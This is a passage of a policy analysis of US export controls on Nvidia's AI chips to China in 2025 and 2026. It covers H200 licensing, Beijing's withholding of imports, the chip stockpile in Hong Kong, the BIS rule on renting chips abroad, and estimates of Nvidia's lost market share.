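Some of the conditions apply to the Chinese buyer, which must explain how it will secure its buildings and screen its customers. It cannot give military users access. If it rents out computing power, it must also agree not to transfer the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS approves. The exporter must give BIS a list of the customers in China and seven other countries or territories who will use the chips remotely.

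Read literally, the condition on weights could stop Alibaba or Tencent, which both run cloud services, from publishing the weights of models they trained on licensed H200s, as Chinese companies often do with their models. Chinese officials had also worried in 2025 that H20 license applications might reveal client information, and the new rule requires more of it. Beijing's later reluctance to allow H200 imports may therefore have been partly a response to the American terms, although no official has been reported as giving that reason.

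According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to companies with a Chinese parent, and the text of the rule applies it to their operations outside China. So ByteDance might get a license to put H200s in a data center it owned in Beijing, but normally not in one in Malaysia.

### Ten approved buyers and few deliveries

Beijing showed signs of resisting the H200 before the rule took effect. In a short notice of the rule on January 13, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Roy (2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. Chinese officials had asked some technology companies that month to halt their orders.

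By May, Washington had licensed H200 sales to about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in the article. But China's National Development and Reform Commission also had to approve every purchase. In mid-July, an American trade official testified to Congress that exports under the licenses had so far been tiny.

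Beijing began to relent that month. The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training models, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

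This division protected Chinese chipmakers where they were most competitive, in running finished models. Running a model demands less of hardware and software than training one, and DeepSeek had reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. According to IDC, running models is also the larger part of the market, so Beijing was reserving most of the demand for domestic suppliers.

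The first significant deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one of Reuters' sources. Other sources said small quantities had also entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two of Reuters' sources. These may largely be the same chips as the roughly 500,000 that Nvidia was reportedly holding in August, most of which it had built for Chinese customers.

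| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Allowed by US licenses (about ten companies, up to 100,000 each) | up to about 1 million |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Possible total of Chinese import approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

All of these numbers come from unnamed sources, and the first assumes that every company had the maximum allowance. But only large errors would change their order in the table, because Beijing's reported ceiling was about a fifth of Washington's and deliveries were well below both.

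Regulators also wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, off the mainland, according to the Financial Times. The city lacks the electricity to run them, according to a Tom's Hardware headline. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Huawei's data center at Horinger needs about 170 megawatts for all its computing equipment.

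### The missing approval was Chinese

The stockpile's location in Hong Kong is good evidence that the Chinese government, rather than the US government, was holding the chips back. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping an H200 there requires a license. Unless the 600,000 chips were smuggled in, they had already passed US controls and were waiting for Beijing's permission.

Prices on China's unofficial market suggest that weak demand for the H200 is not the explanation, although Kress had partly blamed growing competition in China when H20 orders failed to appear in 2025. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is roughly $105,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Strong worldwide demand for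 AI chips may explain some of the increase, but sellers could not charge such prices if Chinese customers were satisfied with what they could buy legally.

The stockpile of H200s that Beijing gave up was equivalent to 600,000 H100s, because the two chips have the same peak speed. That is about two-thirds of the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. If Nvidia had delivered those H200s in the first half of 2026, in addition to everything IDC counted, its unit share would have been 49% instead of 34%. The true effect would have been different, because some buyers would have taken H200s in place of other Nvidia cards and some in place of Chinese ones.

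Once the United States had granted licenses for the H200, Chinese approval became the limit on shipments. Loosening US policy on the chip further would have changed little, because Chinese companies had imported only a small part of what Washington already allowed.

Washington still barred Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Servers with these chips cost more than 20 million yuan on China's unofficial market, at least three times as much as those with H200s. If these were eight-chip B200 servers, they were only about 2.3 times as fast, so buyers paid more per unit of computing speed. Chinese companies clearly wanted Blackwell chips too, but there is no way to tell how many Beijing would have admitted if the US had allowed their sale.

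### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. She said that "we are no longer shipping" these products to China and that the company's forecast did not include any. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

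The new information was that shipments had stopped. The forecast alone would have revealed little, because in August Nvidia (2026) had also assumed that it would get no data-center computing revenue from China in the coming quarter, but it then made such sales.

The $2.4 billion was about 40 times what Nvidia had earned from H20s under the 2025 licenses, but 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If customs officials valued the chips at the price Chinese customers paid, the 25% tariff would have been about $600 million.

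Nvidia did not disclose the number of chips. A year earlier, an H200 server on China's unofficial market had cost about 2 million yuan, or $35,000 per chip. Nvidia's own price was probably lower, because that figure includes the rest of the server and a smuggler's profit. At $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 69,000 chips, so the actual number was probably higher. Either more companies received H200s than the news reports mention, or Nvidia had already booked sales of some of the chips in Hong Kong.

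At the same price, the whole stockpile would be worth about $21 billion. Nvidia's reported sales were only a fraction of that, so the company or its partners probably still owned most of the stockpile. They should be able to sell the H200s in other countries, which Nvidia had trouble doing with the H20 in 2025.

Huang had resigned the week before the halt while facing allegations about his personal relationships, including one with a suspected Chinese spy, and Kress had become interim chief executive. As a result, Nvidia's sales to China were under heightened scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*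 (2026).

Political pressure in Washington is therefore a plausible reason for the halt. Another is Beijing's refusal to admit chips that had already reached Hong Kong, because Nvidia had little reason to send more while 600,000 were waiting there. The two explanations are compatible, since a company under investigation at home would more readily give up a business that was already going badly. The US withdrawing the licenses does not seem to be the cause, as Reuters and Bloomberg both described the chips as approved by the US at the time.

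The statement also did not cover everything Nvidia sells in China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 per card, close to the price of an H20.

An order of that size could sharply raise Nvidia's unit share, even with the H200 still unavailable, if Nvidia delivered the 3 million additional cards and IDC included them in its count. IDC counted only 2.008 million accelerator cards of all brands in the first half of 2026. But the orders may not be filled. Beijing had already made companies cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in September 2025. Beijing would also have to accept a huge purchase of American cards when it wanted companies to run their models on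 Chinese ones.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left unregulated in 2023. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

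The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, two days after Nvidia announced its halt. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. But the law firm Wiley Rein calls it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

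Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 333 B200s. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold.

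BIS anticipated some ways around this limit. Data centers count together if their operator has linked them to work as a single system, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading one large training run over several buildings. The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance, it may need a license at that point, even though the original sale was legal.

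Running models is harder to restrict in this way, because the chips do not all have to work together. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centers and divide its users among them. This may not trouble the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) much, since the official summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the agency's aim as stopping companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips.

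The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses posts for a social media feed or products for an online shop. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to select videos for TikTok. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator or BIS would have to check what the customer was running.

Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there are more likely to end up in China. The US exemption comes with reporting requirements, and the limit on renting still applies. An American cloud company can send B200s to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, unless it knows that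 Chinese companies will use more than the threshold amount.

### How much computing Chinese companies rented

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS did not give a figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's revenue figures do not show it either, because they classify sales by the buyer's location, and the buyer of a rented chip is the data center operator.

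Under the rule, data centers that already provide more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Officials are unlikely to have included that deadline unless they believed such data centers existed, so at least some Chinese customers were probably renting the equivalent of more than 760 H100s at a single site.

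That is a very low minimum. Even 100 data centers exactly at the threshold would provide only about 76,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Huawei's site at Horinger and under 9% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. A few very large sites could provide several times as much. The rule is consistent with either case, so although it shows that the government took renting seriously, it can't be used to estimate how much renting there was.

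If Chinese companies were renting hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips, Nvidia had kept far more of their business than its share of domestic shipments suggests.

The new rule puts some of that business at risk. The legal status of the earlier rentals may also be disputed, because BIS made claims about it in the rule that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Companies that lose access abroad will have to find computing power elsewhere, and they can no longer count on licensed H200s. They could buy more Chinese chips, but Huawei already cannot meet demand. They could also buy Nvidia cards that need no US license, if Beijing allows the imports.

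## How much of the fall the US controls explain

Nvidia's shipments in China rose between 2023 and 2025 even as its share fell. Foreign vendors together shipped about 1.2 million cards there in 2023, by IDC's count, and Nvidia alone shipped 2.2 million in 2025. Chinese vendors' shipments rose from about 200,000 cards to 1.65 million over the same period. If they had shipped only 200,000 in 2025, Nvidia would have had 86% of the market with the same sales.

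The US controls explain the fall only to the extent that they helped Chinese vendors grow or kept Nvidia from growing faster. They could have done this by blocking sales, making the chips Nvidia could still sell less attractive, or giving Beijing and Chinese buyers a reason to switch.

### Blocked sales, weaker chips and distrust

If a US rule blocked sales of a product, those sales should stop suddenly when the rule takes effect, while customers still have open orders and nothing has changed in China. The H20 fits this pattern very well. Nvidia's H20 sales to China fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter of the April 2025 letter to zero in the next, before Chinese regulators had acted.

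If Nvidia lost share because the US limits weakened its chips, it would keep making sales, but customers who were free to choose would shift toward rivals, especially for the work the limits had slowed. For the H20, that work is training and processing long prompts. The evidence is mixed. Huawei's 910C is about five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. But the H20 still earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Many of Huawei's customers were state bodies, which were not entirely free to choose.

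Distrust is the hardest of the three to establish. It would require evidence that buyers or officials rejected good, legal and available Nvidia chips because of something the US had done. Beijing did reject the RTX Pro 6000D and most of the licensed H200s, but its motive is less clear, because it had already wanted a domestic chip industry for a decade.

In September 2024, seven months before the H20 cutoff, a Huawei representative told *Caijing* that the H20 was still on sale but that supplies could stop at any moment and it was necessary to prepare for the worst, ChinaTalk reports. Huawei had an obvious interest in spreading that view, but the warning turned out to be right.

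### One million more Nvidia cards

Suppose Nvidia had sold *x* million more cards in China in 2025, and a fraction *d* of them had replaced cards from other vendors. In a market of about 4 million cards, its share would have been:

Nvidia's share = (2.2 + *x*) ÷ (4.0 + (1 − *d*) × *x*)

For one million extra cards, the formula gives these results:

| Extra Nvidia cards that replace Chinese ones | Total market | Nvidia's share |
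|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 million | 64% |
| Half | 4.5 million | 71% |
| All | 4.0 million | 80% |

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that Chinese buyers wanted more accelerators than anyone could sell them, so they would have bought a million Nvidia cards as well as all the Chinese cards they bought. The 80% figure is based on the assumption that they would buy only a fixed number of cards, perhaps because of limited budgets or space, and would have preferred Nvidia's.

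The real loss was close to one million cards. Nvidia's estimates imply that it lost about 850,000 H20 sales to the license requirement by late July 2025, before Beijing had taken any of its reported measures. Adding only those cards would raise Nvidia's share from the actual 55% to between 63% and 76%, a gain of 8 to 21 points. That is between a quarter and two-thirds of the fall in its share from 2023 to 2025, which was at most 31 points. The estimate could overstate the loss because some of the orders probably came from companies stocking up before a ban, but it also leaves out any sales lost in the last five months of the year.

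The lower end looks more realistic. Huawei, which shipped half the Chinese cards, was short of memory and would probably have sold everything it could make even with H20s on the market. McGuire thinks Chinese production of AI chips is almost certainly falling behind demand. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to the Institute for Progress, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, but even half of those orders would have represented a lot of unmet demand.

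Chinese buyers could well have taken both Nvidia's cards and its rivals' in the first half of 2026. If Nvidia had also shipped the 530,000 cards it lost in that half-year, the market would have grown by about a third, more slowly than in the two years to 2025, when it nearly tripled. There is some evidence against this. Chinese data centers left many of their cards idle in 2024, and the market hardly grew in the first half of 2026, when rivals' cards replaced Nvidia's.

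To keep a 95% share, Nvidia would have needed to sell 3.8 million of the 4 million cards, 1.6 million more than it shipped. If AMD had still sold its 160,000, all the Chinese vendors combined would have sold about 40,000, far fewer than they had already sold in 2023. If the extra Nvidia cards had added to total sales instead of replacing rivals' cards, Nvidia would have needed to sell 32 million extra.

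Alibaba and Baidu would probably have used some of their own chips even without the controls. If they had kept their 381,000 cards and AMD had kept its sales, Nvidia's market share could have been at most about 87%. But the controls may also have contributed to the use of in-house chips, because TrendForce expected the April 2025 license requirement to push Chinese cloud companies to invest more in them.

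Counting cards understates the effect of the limits on speed, because without them Chinese customers would have bought fewer but more powerful cards. The $16 billion that three Chinese companies were going to spend on 1.3 million H20s would have bought about 460,000 H200s at $35,000 each, a rough price from China's unofficial market. Adding those to Nvidia's actual 2025 sales raises its share of cards sold by only about 5 points, but raises its share of the computing power sold by Nvidia and Huawei combined from 33% to about 57%.

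### Which falls followed which rules

Nvidia's share did not drop after the first US limit, although it should have dropped after each new limit if the controls drove the fall. GPU servers rose from 89% of Chinese spending on servers with accelerators in 2022 to 92% in 2023, according to IDC's figures in Zhitong Finance and an earlier summary.

GPU servers' share of spending then dropped from 92% to 69% in 2024, according to IDC. Spending on them still rose by about three-quarters, to $15 billion, but spending on servers with other accelerators rose from just over $700 million to almost $7 billion. The GPU share is a rough guide to Nvidia's position, since some Chinese companies make GPUs and some of the other accelerators are foreign, but the drop is probably too large for these differences to explain.

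The drop came in the first full year of the November 2023 limits and before the H20 license requirement. That timing is consistent with Nvidia's weaker chips sending customers to Huawei. But Huawei also had far more chips to sell in 2024 because of the dies it got from TSMC, and Chinese state buyers were already favoring it. China Mobile, a state telecom company, issued tenders for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's chips, according to ChinaTalk. Some Chinese articles suggested that domestic chips accounted for 85% of the computing infrastructure China Mobile built that year.

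ChinaTalk also reports that China's economic planning agency had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, except possibly for those that used Huawei chips and were in one of eight designated hubs. Companies' panic buying must also have moved some Nvidia sales from 2024 to 2023. The date of the drop is not enough to separate these causes.

IDC's card counts divide the later fall into three parts.

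| Interval | Points lost by Nvidia | New US limits | Changes in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to first half of 2025 | up to 22 | November 2023 limits; H20 license from April 9, 2025 | Huawei's output grows; state buyers favor its chips |
| First to second half of 2025 | about 17 | H20 license requirement applies throughout | Officials discourage the H20 and stop RTX Pro 6000D orders |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | about 13 | None; the H200 becomes eligible for licenses | Beijing holds back H200 imports; Chinese output grows further |

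The role of US controls is clearest in the last interval. Nvidia's share kept falling even though the US had relaxed its policy, so new US limits cannot be the immediate cause. Their role is most disputed in the middle interval, because the US and Chinese governments were acting at the same time.

TrendForce's forecast of May 2025 helps separate the effect of the US requirement from that of Beijing's measures, because it was made after the H20 letter but before Beijing had acted. The firm expected the new requirement to cut the foreign share of the market by 21.5 points that year, and the share actually fell by 29 points. By this measure, the US requirement accounts for up to three-quarters of the fall, and Beijing's measures and everything else account for the rest. This overstates the requirement's effect, since some of the predicted fall would have happened anyway as Chinese companies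 made more chips.

### What economists have measured

Economists have studied the controls using trade, stock market and company data, but these studies cover many products or companies besides Nvidia's chips and its Chinese customers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) comes closest to Nvidia's case, using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment.

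The study compares changes in exports of restricted products to China before and after each rule with changes in exports of the same products to other countries and of unrestricted chip products to China. This removes trends that affect a product everywhere or all chip trade with China. The study estimates that the controls reduced US exports of the affected chips to China by about 21%, but the margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to a fall of about 39%.

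Most of Nvidia's accelerators ship from Taiwan, so the study's estimate for Taiwan is more relevant. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about 26%, and no other country in the study saw a similar fall. But the product categories cover far more than AI accelerators, and the data end before the H20 license requirement. The result supports the view that the earlier controls blocked a good deal of trade, but it doesn't show how much of that trade was Nvidia's.

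The largest effect in the study is on exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries, which rose by 66%. Those from the European Union more than doubled. Chinese companies were apparently buying tools wherever they still could, partly because they expected more restrictions. If so, the controls sped up some of the investment that later allowed China to make more chips, although Bonnet and colleagues point out that China's industrial policy was encouraging the same purchases.

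Other studies look at restrictions on named Chinese organizations, mainly through the Entity List. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matched 732 listed Chinese entities with supply-chain data. American suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers and also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. Within three years, the suppliers had not found replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers.

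That last finding is good evidence that restrictions make Chinese buyers switch suppliers. The finding about American suppliers does not apply to Nvidia, because it had more customers elsewhere than it could supply. Lawfare cites this research to argue that the US should combine controls with an industrial policy to support the companies that bear the cost.

Listing also hurts the Chinese companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed and unlisted companies from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency. Some Chinese chip designers have been listed, so this part of US policy has probably protected Nvidia's share. Huawei, listed since 2019, is not a typical case.

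The evidence on innovation is less consistent. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that a listing stimulated innovation at the Chinese companies, but other researchers have found that US restrictions reduce Chinese patenting. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the US and allied countries and found no substantial evidence of harm.

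*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a more extreme case, in which the US stops all chip trade with China. In its model, American companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in mainland China gain only $9 billion of that, less than those in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. These figures cover all types of chip, so the pattern may not hold for AI chips. Chinese buyers who can't get an Nvidia accelerator have no European or Japanese equivalent.

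### Did the controls hand the market to Huawei?

Nvidia blames the controls for the fall. A spokesperson said in December 2025 that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors", according to *AI chip war*. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has called the company's Chinese rivals "giants" and said that it was "competing just fine" before the controls, ABC News reports. The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) similarly argued that blocking Nvidia's H20 chip would speed up China's efforts to supply itself.

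CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from October 2022, describes an argument that critics made about the first controls. Chinese designers' chips were too slow to win customers, and without enough customers the designers could not improve them. Critics argued that the controls would break this cycle by sending Chinese designers the money that had been going to Nvidia and AMD.

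The best evidence for this is that Chinese vendors' shipments grew by nearly half between the first and second halves of 2025, after the US cut off sales of the H20 to China.

But extra demand probably didn't produce those cards. Huawei's output depended on its stocks of foreign memory and on dies from TSMC, most of which it had secured before the H20 letter. The controls also held Huawei back considerably. ITIF itself notes that TSMC manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. Without any US controls, Nvidia could have sold its best chips in China, but Huawei could have used TSMC's best factories and bought all the Korean memory it wanted. Huang's comparison of Nvidia's present share with its past 95% doesn't account for competition from an unrestricted Huawei.

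Nvidia's defenders can answer that the damage will come later, because guaranteed customers pay for new factories and give developers a reason to write software for Chinese chips. There are signs of both. SMIC plans to double its capacity in 2026 for the type of chip Huawei uses, according to the newsletter AI Central, and DeepSeek optimized its V4 model to run on Ascends, according to Brookings. Huang was still warning in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

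The argument that the controls will eventually strengthen Huawei is plausible, but it is much weaker as an explanation of Nvidia's share in 2025. Strengthening Huawei may take a long time. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's worldwide output through 2028, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

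### Computing power instead of market share

Supporters of the controls mostly don't dispute that Nvidia lost sales. They argue that Beijing meant to replace Nvidia anyway and that the controls should be judged by how much computing power China has. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a strict supporter of the controls, says the US should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes.

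Beijing's ambition to make more of its own chips predates the controls. Bonnet and colleagues note that the Made in China 2025 plan set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the domestic market by 2025. The national chip fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019.

McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, falling to 2% in 2027. He deliberately assumed a high Huawei output of 800,000 chips in 2025, which turned out to almost exactly match IDC's count. The researcher Lennart Heim told The Wire China that two or three million Huawei chips would be "tiny" beside US production, which he put at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs over 2025 and 2026.

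How many chips the controls kept from China depends on how many it would have bought without them, not on Nvidia's worldwide output. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had bought even 10% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, it would have received 2.3 million, over two and a half times Huawei's expected output. Chinese cloud companies might not have bought that many, since they spend far less than American ones, but McGuire argues that they spend less mainly because they cannot get the chips.

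The most serious objection is that Chinese AI companies have done well despite the controls. According to a second Brookings commentary, the controls seem to have had limited effect, since DeepSeek and Alibaba still developed highly capable models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) credits permitted hardware, efficient model designs and better software.

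DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against the controls, because it trained its V3 model on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally. According to McGuire, the company also says that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and nobody knows how large the gap would be if Chinese companies could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

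Another dispute is whether selling chips would give the US influence over Chinese AI. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points to Alibaba's Qwen models, which overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open models. Many of their users are Western companies that run them on American chips, so buying American hardware evidently doesn't commit customers to American models.

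Supporters and critics of the controls make opposite assumptions about the fraction *d* in the formula above. If most blocked Nvidia cards had no Chinese replacement, the controls reduced China's computing power but explain only a small part of the fall in Nvidia's share. The controls explain much more of the fall, but reduced China's computing power much less, if Chinese cards replaced nearly all the blocked ones. Nobody can consistently claim both that the controls gave Huawei the market and that Huawei is too small to matter. Evidence of unmet demand in 2025 and 2026 favors the supporters' assumption, at least for now.

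### When either government can stop a sale

A third group holds that American and Chinese policy reinforced each other. Brookings argues that the reversals over the H20 convinced Beijing that American chip companies were no longer reliable partners. It quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who says large H200 purchases would renew China's dependence on a platform that Washington "has repeatedly demonstrated it is willing to restrict".

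Brookings also gives reasons that have little to do with the controls. Beijing may care more about building a strong chip industry than about having the best AI models immediately, and more about spreading AI through the economy than about winning a race. Brookings compares this with payment cards, where China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved.

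The comparison with payment cards somewhat weakens the idea that distrust was decisive, because the US had no export controls on them. Beijing excluded the foreign companies simply to help a Chinese one. The best counterargument is that Beijing treated Nvidia differently for most of this period. Its reported restrictions on Nvidia also began within four months of the H20 cutoff, which suggests that the cutoff at least affected their timing.

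The commentary overstates the result when it says that US chip companies have "exactly zero market share" in China. IDC put Nvidia alone at 34% for the first half of 2026. Later events also count against McGuire's reading of Beijing's motives. He thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, but the US then offered the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast, and Beijing still admitted very few. Beijing could conceivably be holding out for Blackwell. President Trump said China "chose not to" buy the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

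Lost sales are easy to attribute when only one government was blocking a chip, as the US was with the H20 from April to July 2025 and Beijing was with the RTX Pro 6000D that September. When a sale needs approval from both, it is often impossible to determine how much of the loss each caused. Their conditions for the H200 may even have conflicted. AI Central reports that the US required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, which left no legal way to satisfy both.

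Further US restrictions now look likely. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says scrutiny of Nvidia has made them more likely in both Congress and the White House, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts say such pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Most of Nvidia's remaining sales in China are of cards that still need no license, and these sales are the most at risk.
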